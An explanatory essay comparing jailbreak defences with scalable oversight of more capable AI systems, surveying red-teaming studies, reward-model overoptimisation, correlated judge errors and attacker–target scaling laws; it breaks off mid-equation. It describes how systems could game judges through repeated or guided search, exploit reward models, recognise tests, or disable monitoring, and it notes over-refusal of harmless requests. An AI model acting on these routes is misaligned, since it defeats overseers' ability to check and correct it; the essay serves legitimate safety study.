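# Jailbreak resistance and the oversight of AI systems more capable than their overseers

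## Two problems: users who attack a model, and models their overseers cannot check

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn is dangerous. For example, a model that can help a biology student can also help someone grow a pathogen. Developers therefore build in safeguards to stop models from giving dangerous help, and some users work hard to get past them. Research on jailbreak resistance covers both the safeguards and the attempts to defeat them.

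The second problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, arises as models become more capable. The people who train and check a model have to judge its work, and this gets harder as the work becomes longer, more technical and better than they could produce themselves. In both problems, a developer wants a model to behave as intended when something could make it do otherwise, so one might hope that progress on jailbreaks is also progress on oversight.

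### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A developer first trains a model to predict text. At that stage the model will continue almost any passage and has no settled habit of helping people or refusing them. The standard way to train in these habits is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. For example, raters can tell that a model should not explain how to make a nerve agent. If they mark down such explanations and mark up polite refusals, the model comes to refuse requests of that sort. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), describes the procedure as very effective when raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

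Refusal training teaches a model from examples, and the model generalizes imperfectly from them to requests that nobody anticipated. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a paper on defending small language models, notes that such training may fail against attacks that are new to the model, and that training on curated safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

So developers combine refusal training with other safeguards (technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help). The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) sorts defences by where they act: on the user's prompt before the model processes it, in the model's training, or in the surrounding system. That system may include a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards together,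 so that an attack must defeat all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone.

### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

A jailbreak is a technique by which a user gets past a model's safeguards. Many rely only on wording, such as a request wrapped in a fictional story. People share them online, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. According to an explanation the paper summarises, some jailbreaks work because the prompt sets the model's ability to do a task against its safety training, and the model does the task anyway. Others work because the model has strong skills in an area that its safety training did not cover.

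A universal jailbreak is more serious than a single prompt that happens to work, because it is a reusable technique that gets a model to comply with most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or computer security. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI defines a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

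Ordinary safety tests do not measure how easily a user can jailbreak a model. Two systems may refuse plainly harmful questions equally often but respond differently when a user tries to get around the refusal. For this reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. Measuring resistance requires red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has red-teamed leading models for some years. In December 2025 it reported that safeguards were improving but that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, as the government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

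Red-teaming is useful mainly because it leads to repairs. The attackers find a way past the model's safeguards, the developer trains or filters against it, and the attackers try again. When FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defence already existed. The cycle depends on a competent person being able to look at the model's answer and see that the attack succeeded. Recognising working instructions for a weapon may take an expert, but there are experts who can do it.

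### Scalable oversight

An overseer is a person or model that judges, monitors or trains another model. A capability gap is the difference in general ability between two parties, here the overseer and the model it oversees. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the challenge of supervising an AI system that may be better than people at "most skills relevant to the task at hand". This supervision includes labels, reward signals and written critiques, and it has to stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The paper considers both models that know things the overseer does not and models that act to mislead the overseer.

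The term is older than that definition. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace it to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make good use of limited human oversight. By 2022 the concern had shifted from reviewers' limited time to their limited ability, though a reviewer can lack both.

A reviewer may have to approve a program that they could not have written. Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. They say a human could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer can run tests, though tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. They can read a sample of the code, but a bad function may be somewhere else.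 They can also ask the assistant to explain its work, which means relying on the honesty of the system they are checking.

Now suppose the reviewer approves the code, and the developer uses that approval as a training signal. The training then rewards code that looks right to this reviewer. If the reviewer can't tell whether the code is right, the rating procedure that taught the model to refuse nerve-agent questions may teach it to write code that looks right but isn't.

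Researchers have proposed several ways to oversee models whose work people cannot check. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In weak-to-strong supervision, a developer trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and hopes it will perform better than those labels. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Companies routinely use jailbreak safeguards on commercial models, however.

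### The problems side by side

| | A user attacks a model | A model exceeds its overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | A person outside the company | Possibly the model itself; possibly nobody, since honest mistakes also slip past a reviewer |
| What can the overseer verify? | Usually the whole answer, with an expert's help | Part of the work, or only how it looks |
| How many tries does the adversary get? | As many as money, patience and account bans allow | One with every task the model performs |
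| Does anyone notice a failure? | Often, through red-teaming, logs or users who publish their jailbreaks | Perhaps not, if the flaw lies in the part nobody could check |
| Can the developer repair it afterwards? | Usually, with a new filter or more training, though leaked information stays leaked | Only after somebody finds it, and perhaps only by retraining the model |

These are tendencies, with exceptions in both columns. For example, careful criminals don't publish their jailbreaks, and many mistakes by very capable models are easy to spot.

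Repeated attempts help the defender as well as the attacker, because each failure is a chance to learn. A user whose request fails will probably try again, and FAR.AI describes what follows as a race that ends when the attacker finds a model weak enough to break, gives up, or attracts the attention of security staff. An overseer of a more capable system may get no such lessons, so Bowman and colleagues want techniques that people can apply correctly on the first attempt, without an expert to check the result.

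Oversight failures are also harder to repair than a leaky filter. Bodkin and colleagues consider flaws in the code and experiments that AI systems now produce for AI research. Such a flaw can pass into the next model a company trains, where it may be impossible to detect and can be removed only by training the model again.

### Weak and strong models as stand-ins

Nobody can run the obvious experiment on scalable oversight, because it would need a system that surpasses every human expert and an answer key that, by assumption, no human could write. Researchers instead use a weaker model and a weaker overseer, so that someone more capable than both can grade the answers.

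Bowman and colleagues use human participants to study the oversight of more capable models. Their design, which they took from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who stand in for all of humanity overseeing a superhuman system, try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. They get no help from the experts, who judge the results at the end. In the paper's example, non-clinicians try to get only sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both medical research and a great deal of bad information.

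The sandwich design is delicate because it needs participants who are less capable than the model and experts who are more capable. In the first trial, each of two question-answering tasks had five participants, and on each task one of the five, working alone, beat the model's best result. On the exam questions, that person scored 84 per cent, against 57 per cent for the others. The researchers excluded both high scorers because they didn't meet the first requirement. The second gets harder to meet as models improve, because fewer experts are better than the model.

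Burns and colleagues replaced the people with a small model and used a large model to represent the superhuman system. The researchers train the small model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see what it can do with good supervision. Comparing the two versions shows how much of its ability the large model keeps when supervision is poor. The method works with any pair of models and needs no human participants, so experiments are quick.

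Other researchers make the same substitution in games. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, pit a typically weaker "Guard" against a stronger "Houdini" that tries to get past it, as a tractable proxy for weak overseers and strong systems in the real world. Some jailbreak research does this too, using one model to write the attacks on another. In all of these experiments, the experimenter can set the capability gap by swapping one of the models for a weaker or stronger one.

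Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their set-up, both of which may well make their results better than humans would get when supervising a superhuman model. First, their large model may have learned little about how small models go wrong, so it had no easy way to copy its supervisor's errors, whereas a future system will probably have learned a great deal about how humans go wrong. Second, today's models learned from text in which people perform the tasks well, which may make good performance easier to bring out. There would be no such text for superhuman skills.

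### Work that already outruns its reviewers

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues wrote that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. By late 2026 models had surpassed most of their evaluators in at least some fields, most clearly in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof by working with the company's Claude models. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than humans had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

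A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof as correct. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the short part that needed human judgement, and software confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then accepted the proof without anyone having to follow the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

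People can sometimes verify work that is far beyond their own abilities. They can do this in mathematics when a claim is short and precise and can be tested mechanically. A hostile system could still attack the test. Aaronson saw no sign of that in this case, but thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use remaining flaws in Lean to "prove" a falsehood. Running several independent checkers is a sensible response, and it applies defence in depth to oversight.

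Verification does not solve the shortage of attention either. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematical manuscripts at once. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that a result becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that people have limited attention for this. Their complaint is about understanding more than correctness, but an overseer deciding what to do with a result needs some of both.

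Most software has no equivalent of the Lean checker, because "does what the user wanted" cannot be stated as a theorem to prove. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for an expert to understand.

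Companies that build AI systems already know how to make them hard to jailbreak. It is unclear whether they can use the same methods to supervise systems whose work evaluators cannot fully check.

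## Arguments for and against carrying jailbreak defences over to stronger systems

Developers can defend a model against its users because they can usually recognise a harmful answer, try many attacks before real attackers do, and patch the model after a failure. To oversee a more capable system with the same methods, they would need to be able to do all three with that system.

### Recognising a bad answer

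A filter on a model's output is easy to build if harm is easy to spot. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) discusses cases where harm is hard to spot. In its hypothetical example, an AI system writes a complex business plan for cutting costs, and the recommendations subtly exclude clients with certain characteristics. A manager could read the whole plan and miss the problem.

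Filtering a model's answers for harm can be provably impossible. For any language model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to set but take a long calculation to solve. Another theorem covers filters on prompts. Some models will answer harmful requests that no filter running significantly faster than the model can detect, because such a filter cannot finish the calculation that would expose the request.

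The models in these proofs are contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorems don't show that any commercial model behaves this way. They do rule out a general guarantee that an outside filter will work on a model whose internal workings the developer can't read. The developer could use a filter as capable as the model, but would then need some way to check the filter.

Overseers can sometimes tell whether an output is correct even when the system that produced it is far more capable than they are. If a system wrote a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, for example, they could verify it with Lean's proof checker, but they would have no such checker for a business plan.

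### Rehearsing attacks and patching failures

Even against ordinary users, safety tests cover only a tiny part of what a model will face once deployed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a test typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. For each test query, including failed attacks, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, which is often small but above zero. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases, and extrapolate to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time.

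The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. A model that recognises tests would break the first assumption, because its behaviour in the sample would be weak evidence of its behaviour afterwards. A red team is also limited to rehearsing attacks that it can think of or generate, and a system more capable than the team may find others.

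Patching works only if the developer notices the failure and can recover from it. If a few bad decisions can't do lasting harm, the developer can keep collecting mistakes and retraining the system on them. But if an agent's mistake is to disable the monitoring that would have revealed it, the developer may learn of the problem too late to patch it.

### The overseer as a target

An overseer's judgements during training shape what the system becomes, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) bases an argument on this. The paper distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helpers, the AI systems developers use to train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the helper is usually a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new answers.

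If a reward model overrates long answers, the main system's answers will get longer in training, whether or not the extra length is useful. Nobody has to intend this, and the main system doesn't need to know that the reward model exists. This differs from jailbreaking, where a user has to go looking for a flaw, because training itself rewards the main system for finding and using the reward model's flaws.

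The argument holds only if the helpers have flaws worth finding, and FAR.AI thought that every machine learning system of the time did. One of the best defences for image classifiers could guarantee only 54.6 per cent accuracy against changes too small for people to see, less than the 62 per cent that an undefended classifier from 2012 had managed on unaltered images. In Go, superhuman skill did not make the program KataGo robust. Researchers trained an attacking program with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo.

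FAR.AI's 2023 post gives several proposals subjective ratings for how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper.

| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
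| Imitating a helper that can consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that give no training signal | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training a system to imitate humans is fairly safe because it doesn't reward the system for impressing a judge, but the system's performance only reaches about human level. Auditing tools are safer than reward models because the system is likewise not trained directly to satisfy them. But if a developer adjusts the training and tries again whenever an audit finds a problem, the process still selects to some extent for systems that pass the audit.

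FAR.AI gave a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), 45 per cent that they would solve it afterwards, and 35 per cent that they never would. It counted robustness as solved as long as nobody could in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. If the solution comes afterwards, developers will have trained the first transformative systems with exploitable helpers. FAR.AI therefore favoured methods that tolerate a fallible helper. For example, a developer could correct the helper, return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and resume training. This would only require that the same exploit not work on the helper repeatedly.

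### How training against a judge goes wrong

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the language model's outputs rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept improving.

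They fitted a curve to the true score, R. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's behaviour has moved from where it started. If the language model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best, then

R = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects the initial gain and β reflects how quickly exploitation reduces it. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than the original model's average answer. With reinforcement learning, the true score similarly rises and then falls, following R = d(α − β log d).

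Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More surprisingly, a 6-billion-parameter language model exploited a given reward model no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter language model did. This is encouraging for weak overseers, though the comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

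### The sample-efficiency reply

In the online discussion of FAR.AI's post, one critic agreed that reward models are exploitable but thought this mattered much less than FAR.AI did, because developers can keep collecting human ratings while training continues. When the main system exploits a flaw in the reward model, people rate the resulting answers poorly, and the reward model learns from those ratings. The reward model therefore only has to judge the answers the main system currently gives, until new ratings arrive, rather than withstand every possible attack.

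On this view, a reward model with poor robustness has poor sample efficiency, meaning it needs a lot of ratings. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and companies have commercial reasons to improve sample efficiency further, so the critic expected the problem to shrink.

FAR.AI's side accepted part of this but thought that the number of ratings needed might become impractical. If people have to correct most exploits one at a time, the developer might as well drop the reward model and use human ratings directly. Human feedback had also mostly brought out skills that models already had. Teaching them new, superhuman skills might require much more training, which would give them more opportunities to exploit the reward model.

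The curves from Gao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much fresh ratings help. Suppose a developer divides the training into k rounds and builds a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k, so the total true score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement is βd log k, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the experiment tested.

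The critic also suggested direct preference optimisation, which trains the main system on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation still occurs with this method and two similar ones, in models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

A later paper by FAR.AI researchers, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), partly supports the critic. Its helper is a lie detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Flagged answers go to an expensive simulated rater that prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap simulated rater that usually prefers a lie. With the detector set to catch 99 per cent of lies, undetected lies fell from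 34 per cent of answers for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent for one with 405 billion.

Better learning was a disadvantage when the detector missed more lies, because larger reward models then learned the cheap rater's preference for those lies more accurately. Deception still fell as model size increased, partly because larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. The detector was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. In one family of models, detectors trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful answers when set to catch 90 per cent of lies.

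Hollinsworth and colleagues could rely on an expensive rater who recognised lies. The critic's argument similarly depends on the AI being unable to fool the people giving feedback, as the critic acknowledged. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* illustrates what happens otherwise with a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing they are wrong. More marking by the same teacher won't fix this, and a student who learns quickly will discover the teacher's mistakes sooner.

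The critic has to assume that people can recognise an exploit when they see it, and that they will see it soon enough. FAR.AI has to assume that helpers stay exploitable as they improve, and that the main system can find new flaws faster than people correct them. They also disagree about the harm. The critic expected a fooled reward model to produce a worse product, which the company would notice and fix. FAR.AI's side worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could create a tendency to work against the developers, and that later corrections might only teach the system to hide that tendency.

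### Searching for an answer that passes

A judge with a very low error rate can still be easy to beat if the system gets enough attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 0.1 per cent of bad answers. A single bad answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of rejection. If a system tries 1,000 independent bad answers, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. With 100 answers it is about 10 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. To keep the risk at 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the judge could approve only about one bad answer in 100,000.

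Some answers are more likely to fool the judge than others. If n answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of fooling it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues use this formula for deployment risk.

The calculation changes if the judge's errors are correlated. Suppose the 1,000 answers are near copies, so that the judge approves either all of them or none. The system then has only a 0.1 per cent chance of success, but success means 1,000 bad approvals and a trick it can reuse, much like a universal jailbreak. The average number of bad approvals is one whether or not the errors are correlated.

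Correlation between judges is worse for the defender. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two independent judges who each approve 0.1 per cent of bad answers would both approve only one in a million, so 1,000 attempts would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time. The researchers measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the outputs of openly available models. If that figure also applied to these much more accurate judges, they would both approve about one bad answer in 4,000. The chance of success over 1,000 attempts would rise to 22 per cent.

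Defence in depth with several judges is weaker than it would be if the judges made mistakes independently. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, choosing two judges from different model families lowered the correlation between them but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

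To expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues ask both judges about a claim and its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. However, this check does not catch judges that consistently choose the wrong side.

Guided search helps the attacker most. Suppose a bad answer fools the judge only if each of ten yes-or-no features is set correctly. Only one combination in 1,024 works, so a blind search may take about a thousand attempts. If the judge gives a score that rises with each feature that is set correctly, the system can change one feature at a time and succeed in about ten attempts. Reward models give scores like this, though real flaws are rarely this simple.

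In practice a system will also produce some good answers, and the reliability of an approval depends on what proportion are good. Suppose the judge approves every good answer and 0.1 per cent of bad ones. Then about one approval in a thousand is wrong if half the answers are good, but about half are wrong if only one answer in a thousand is good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related result about mathematical reasoning: the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

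Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied repeated attempts at programming problems and found that code could pass a limited set of tests but fail a more thorough one. When they accounted for the harm of faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Stronger models produced fewer false passes, so greater ability can make a judge's approval more trustworthy. That advantage could disappear if training teaches the system to aim for approval instead of a correct answer.

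### What the arguments predict

The two sides expect different results from experiments and from real systems:

- **Attacks on models:** If robustness improves with general ability, stronger targets should be harder to jailbreak. If FAR.AI is right, weaker attackers should keep finding ways in, as they did in Go.
- **Deployed safeguards:** Both sides should expect repeated testing and patching to make attacks more expensive where experts can recognise harm. Neither argument implies that the last jailbreak will ever disappear.
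- **Oversight games:** A weaker overseer should do worse as the capability gap grows, especially when it can't check the stronger model's claims.
- **AI judges:** Heavy optimisation should raise a judge's scores after real quality has stopped improving. The critic would expect regular human corrections to prevent most of this, as long as people can see the mistakes.
- **Weak supervision:** A strong model should be able to see past a weak supervisor's random errors. It should have more trouble with systematic ones, because those are easier to learn.
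- **Observed misbehaviour:** The critic's view implies that companies will notice and fix most cheating as models improve. FAR.AI's implies that cheating will continue wherever it earns a reward, and that some of it will become harder to detect.

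## Jailbreak experiments with attackers weaker and stronger than their targets

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another to see how success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. They tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets. The attacker was much weaker than the target in some pairs and much stronger in others.

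The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection for testing safeguards. The attackers wrote in ordinary language, as human red-teamers do, and rephrased a request when the target refused it. A model with its safety training intact may refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first trained the attackers not to refuse. They measured the ability of both attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers fields such as law, physics and psychology.

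More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Successful attackers also tended to score high on the exam's social-science questions. That makes some sense, because an attacker that can only use words has to be persuasive.

### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues fit a curve to each target, using the logit of each exam score. The logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero when p is 0.5, and it stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the logit much more than an increase from 0.50 to 0.55.

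If the attacker scores a on the exam and the target scores t, the attack success rate S follows

logit(S) = k(logit(a) − logit(t)) + b

The slope k measures how strongly success depends on the capability gap. The intercept b is the logit of the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable.

Some early models in Meta's Llama family were exceptions to this pattern and were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their exam scores. The likely reason is unusually heavy safety training, which also made early Llama chat models notorious for refusing harmless requests. A developer can evidently make a model robust without making it more capable, though in this case it became less useful.

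### A forecast for human red-teamers

Exam scores rise with each generation of models, while people stay about equally capable, so Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast how human red-teamers will do against future models. They give the human attacker a score of 0.898, which is also the usual estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU, the older and easier exam from which MMLU-Pro developed. That figure describes a panel of specialists better than it describes any one person.

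The forecast uses a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79. If the target also scores 0.898, the gap is zero, the logit of success is −0.79, and the human succeeds about 31 per cent of the time. For a target that scores 0.95, the logit of success is

1.73 × (2.175 − 2.944) − 0.79 ≈ −2.12

which corresponds to a success rate of about 11 per cent.

There is a problem with the sign of the intercept, however. The paper's appendix adds b, as in the equation above, and the figures of 31 and 11 per cent follow from that. But 19 of the 23 targets that aren't outliers have positive fitted intercepts, which means that an attacker usually succeeds against a target as capable as itself. It is hard to see how a typical target could then have an intercept of −0.79. The sign makes a large difference to the forecast:

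| Target's exam score | Human success if b = −0.79 | Human success if b = +0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.898 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 37% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 10% |

With either sign, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 3.8 when the target's score rises from 0.898 to 0.95. So the forecast is better evidence for a decline in the success rate of human attacks than for any particular success rate.

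Success rates are difficult to compare between studies. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, testers could not always reproduce the rates in the original publications. Researchers use different thresholds for success. Some of the attacks are also several years old and may have worked better on the models of the time.

The forecast also assumes that a curve fitted to models applies to people, that jailbreak techniques don't improve, and that developers don't change how they train models to refuse. A general exam is a crude measure of skill at jailbreaking, and small errors in scores near the top of the scale can change the forecast a lot. Moving from 0.95 to 0.98 takes the forecast from 11 per cent to 2 per cent, but the difference is only three questions in a hundred, and mistakes in an exam's answer key could account for some of that.

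People can also use tools, so a red team or a criminal using a strong open model to write attacks could score above 0.898. The same equation implies that a model becomes easier to jailbreak after its release as better attackers become available. With the negative intercept, the equation gives an attacker that scores 0.80 a 31 per cent chance of success against a target with the same score, and an attacker that scores 0.95 an 87 per cent chance.

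### Safer models, or red-teamers who miss the flaws

A falling success rate could mean that stronger models have fewer flaws, which would be good news, or that they have as many as before and human red-teamers can't find them. Panfilov and colleagues expect manual red-teaming to get harder as models improve, which would happen in either case.

The curve favours the less comforting explanation. It depends only on the gap between the attacker's and target's scores, so if k and b stay the same, models that score 0.80 and 0.98 are equally vulnerable to attackers that match their own scores. With the negative intercept, a human would succeed against the stronger model 2 per cent of the time and an equally capable attacker 31 per cent, so the model would still have flaws that the human failed to exploit. In practice b varies between targets, as the Llama models show, and developers can presumably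 lower it with better safety training.

A developer can test which explanation is right by using a stronger attacker, if one exists. For the most capable model in the world, the only equally capable attacker may be a copy of itself. The developer would then have to trust that copy to look hard for flaws and report what it finds.

Greater human expertise may not reveal new kinds of flaw. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attacks assembled by experts outperformed random combinations of the same techniques on every model, but on the two weakest models the expert attacks mostly exploited weak points that the random search had already exposed.

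Tests of newer models suggest that capability explains only part of the variation in robustness. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested an attack that relies on persuasion alone, with a single message and no feedback. It succeeded in 0.42 per cent of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00 per cent on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63 per cent on Claude Fable 5.1. If robustness depended mainly on general capability, the attack would probably not succeed 18 times as often on a later version of Fable as on an earlier one. The UK AI Security Institute has also found that capability is a poor predictor of robustness in deployed models.

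Those percentages are small partly because they count single attempts, and a determined attacker can keep trying. Researchers have hoped to predict the results of a very large number of attempts from a smaller sample by assuming that success follows a fixed power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that this assumption fails, at least in medium-sized open models. Some requests never succeeded even with around 10,000 attempts each, and the experiment could not determine how many more they would need. A red team that stops after a few hundred attempts may therefore be overconfident about what it knows of a patient attacker's chances.

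Rare successes can still be valuable to an attacker. Some jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily that the target has to decode it, which can make its answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this effect with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. More capable models lost less of their ability, and on average a jailbroken model did about as well as an unimpeded model one or two tiers below it. On every benchmark, a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering normally. If a stronger model is jailbroken half as often but gives much better help when it is, it may be no less dangerous.

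### Model size, adversarial training and computing power

A weak attacker can partly make up for its lack of ability by using more computing power, and a defender can use more too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each side gains from doing so. The researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, used two families of open models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters.

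Most of the models were classifiers that decided, for example, whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. The attacks added a short string of text meant to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. These tasks are very different from asking a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe, but they made it clear whether an attack had succeeded, and even very small models could do them accurately before they were attacked.

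Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the strongest attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, one model was more than fifty times as large as another but easier to fool. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

The exception was a test of harmful requests to chat models, in which larger models were consistently more robust. Those models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) similarly reports that attacks on larger models needed more computing power, but that the models were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak. The benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

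Howe and colleagues then ran rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model to give the correct answers on a mixture of those examples and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size.

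Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. This supports the critic of FAR.AI's post, who expected larger models to need less correction. But each round took more computation with a larger model, and the total computation was also higher.

Adversarial training requires knowing the correct answer to each attacked example. Howe and colleagues knew those answers because a spam email is still spam after someone adds a string of nonsense to it. An overseer who can't tell whether a piece of work is correct doesn't know which answer to train the model to give.

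A defender also has to prepare for attacks that nobody has tried yet. Training against the strongest attack protected models of every size against a weaker one. When the researchers moved the added string from the end of the text to a point slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Greater ability helped models generalize from the attacks they had seen, but only to fairly similar ones.

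To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing power an attacker needed for a 2 per cent success rate. If D is what the defender spends on adversarial training and A is what the attacker needs, the results roughly follow

A = cD^s

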